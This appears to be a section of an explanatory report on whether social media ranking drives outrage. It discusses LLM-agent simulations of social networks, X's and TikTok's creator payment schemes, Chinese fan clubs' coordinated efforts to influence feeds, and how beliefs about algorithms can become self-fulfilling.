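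About 92% of the agents' follows were between supporters of the same party, and a tenth of the posts got 90% of the reposts. More partisan agents had slightly more followers, but partisanship accounted for only about 1% of the variation in follower numbers (a correlation of 0.11). Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. That conclusion goes too far for this version of the simulation, which picked half of each feed by popularity.

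Larooij and Törnberg also ran a better test, in which posts from strangers appeared newest first. Attention became much more equal, and the most-followed agent had 56 followers on average instead of 203. But the link between partisanship and influence got stronger. They suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the posts around them are ordinary. The only change that substantially weakened the link was favouring posts with signs of empathy and reasoning, though this concentrated attention on fewer posts.

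The simulation is some evidence that partisans would attract extra attention even without engagement ranking. It measured who had followers and reposts, not how angrily anyone wrote, so it doesn't show how much anger would remain without the ranking.

### Can language models stand in for people?

Larooij and Törnberg have doubts about their own method, because nobody can see exactly why a language model follows one account and not another, the models can carry social biases, and a whole simulated network is hard to check against a real one. They got similar patterns from two other language models, but those models may well share the same faults.

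The simulation may understate how much ranking affects people. Its agents are language models, which learn to imitate people from text that probably includes many posts from ranked platforms. If ranking led people to rally around partisans, the agents may have learned to do the same from that text, and would do it even in a feed without ranking.

Agents can still predict some human reactions. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), co-written by researchers at Meta, showed real posts from X to 13,835 agents and tested ways to increase engagement with verified news. Adding news to the feed had an effect in the same direction as in a comparable study of people, and the size was similar relative to the amount of news added. This is encouraging for testing where to put news in a feed, but it doesn't show that agents learn to be angry, or calm down,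 as people do.

### Being paid for views

From 2023 to September 2026, X shared revenue with some users who posted there. The payments weren't part of the ranking score, but they gave people another reason to seek views, so fights people picked for money could look like an effect of the ranking. The two rewards also reinforce each other. If the ranking gives an angry post twice the views, it may roughly double what the author earns.

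TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026) argues that X's creator payment program rewarded attention-seeking that X later tried to punish. In January 2026 X more than doubled the money available to creators, according to PPC Land's *X doubles creator revenue pool and offers 1m for top article* (2026). In March it proposed removing the incentive to post about other countries' politics, but Social Media Today reports that Elon Musk dropped the plan after some users complained. In April X cut payments to accounts that posted clickbait.

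X replaced the scheme in September with one for original content. The Desk's *X.com to revamp revenue-sharing program for content creators* (2026) reports that members need at least 500 followers who pay for X and 500,000 views from paying users in three months. Only views by paying users earn money, and fewer than 1% of X's users pay, so the new scheme rewards pleasing or provoking a small and possibly unusual audience. X won't pay for misleading posts or posts with a Community Note, a fact-check written by users. It will pay for commentary and reactions, so a furious post can still qualify if it is original and accurate.

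None of these rules shows that payments made posts angrier. A comparison of accounts just above and just below the 500-follower threshold could test this, since they should otherwise be much alike. If posts from the accounts that could earn money became angrier after they joined, and posts from the others didn't, the payments would be a likely cause.

In May 2023, TikTok began paying some creators for videos longer than a minute. According to *Conspiracy theories and where to find them on TikTok* (2024), the share of long videos in random samples then rose from 0.39% to 1.03%, probably because of the payments, while the share about conspiracy theories stayed stable. Creators seem to have made longer videos without turning to more sensational subjects.

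### How fans test their theories

Some people work together to influence what a feed shows. For *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2025), Xiao, Zheng and colleagues spent two years with 43 organisers from 12 Chinese fan clubs, which try to make their favourite pop stars more visible. Most of the organisers ran clubs with more than 200,000 followers. They estimated that about 10% of followers join in simple daily tasks, such as liking and commenting, and 3% to 5% join in more complicated ones.

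The organisers collect instructions from rival fan groups, try them out, and write tutorials for their own members. An employee of the company behind Weibo, a large Chinese social network, told one organiser that fans should concentrate on the post at the top of a topic. The fans tried this, the topic trended for about two hours, and the organiser declared the new tutorial useful. The test was weak because the topic might have trended anyway.

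A tactic can also work for some fans and backfire for others. On Weibo, fan organisers believe that long chains of replies make a comment more visible if the people replying are paying members who regularly interact with the account. They think Weibo may treat other people's replies as automated and push them to the bottom. Fans of Korean pop stars, whose groups are smaller and easier to organise, therefore let only qualified members use the tactic. Organisers for Chinese stars often tell everyone to avoid it.

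When fans find a tactic that works, the platform may change its rules in response, so a theory that was right when fans started using it can be wrong a few months later. Weibo gave entertainment its own trending list in 2020 after fans had repeatedly pushed their stars up the main one. In 2023, the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays, which fans had used to raise songs in its rankings.

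Fans have an advantage on lists like these, which seem to depend heavily on total activity. In a personalised feed, coordinated likes affect the forecasts for Ana only through what the model learns from them, and perhaps only if it treats her as similar to the fans.

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) examines when users could coordinate to improve a system that learns from their ratings. Suppose most readers like bestsellers and a few like only poetry. A system that captures only the strongest patterns in the ratings may miss the poetry readers and recommend bestsellers to them. If enough bestseller readers deliberately rate a poetry book highly, the system can pick up the weaker pattern and serve the poetry readers better. The effort has to be large enough to change the recommendations, but not so large that the system treats the bestseller readers as poetry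 readers.

The researchers simulated a version of this using data from the book site Goodreads. When 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books added niche titles to their records, recommendations improved for the readers those titles suited, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging by the fan organisers' estimates, getting 80% of a group to take part would be difficult. But trying to influence other people's feeds may be fairly common, since 32 of 100 people in the researchers' survey said they had done it.

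Such campaigns often start because people believe a platform is suppressing certain creators. In the model, the system fails to learn who would like those creators' work, but nobody is suppressing them. People can therefore improve recommendations even when they are wrong about why the recommendations were bad. The company may even benefit from the protest, because participants interact more than they otherwise would.

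### When a false theory comes true

A mistaken theory can become partly true if people who believe it change the records the model learns from. In an invented example, a feed treats posts with and without links alike, but good writers hear that it penalises links and move most of theirs into replies. Everyone else carries on as before. Viewers like 2% of good writers' posts and 0.5% of everyone else's, whether or not the posts contain links.

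| Kind of post | Good writers' posts | Other posts | Average chance of a like |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a link, before the rumour | 100 | 100 | 1.25% |
| Without a link, before the rumour | 100 | 100 | 1.25% |
| With a link, after the rumour | 20 | 100 | 0.75% |
| Without a link, after the rumour | 180 | 100 | 1.46% |

A model that used only the presence of links would now give posts with links lower forecasts. Anyone who tested the rumour would find it true, although posts with links had no such disadvantage before people believed it. A model that also used who wrote each post could avoid most of this error.

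The belief that the algorithm rewards outrage could fulfil itself more directly. If people write angrier posts because they think anger spreads, feeds will contain more anger even if the ranking is neutral, which will seem to confirm the belief. Whether the ranking then starts to favour anger depends on how readers respond. If they get bored or click "not interested", writers who track their results have a reason to stop writing angry posts.

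Advice based on published weights can also change the feed in unintended ways. People who read that a copied link counts as much as 40 likes may start asking readers to copy their links. If readers do so as a favour, copying becomes a poorer sign of interest, and X has a reason to lower its weight. Someone who wrongly believes that one report cancels 468 likes has a reason to write less provocatively, and if enough people do that, the feed could become calmer without any change in the ranking.
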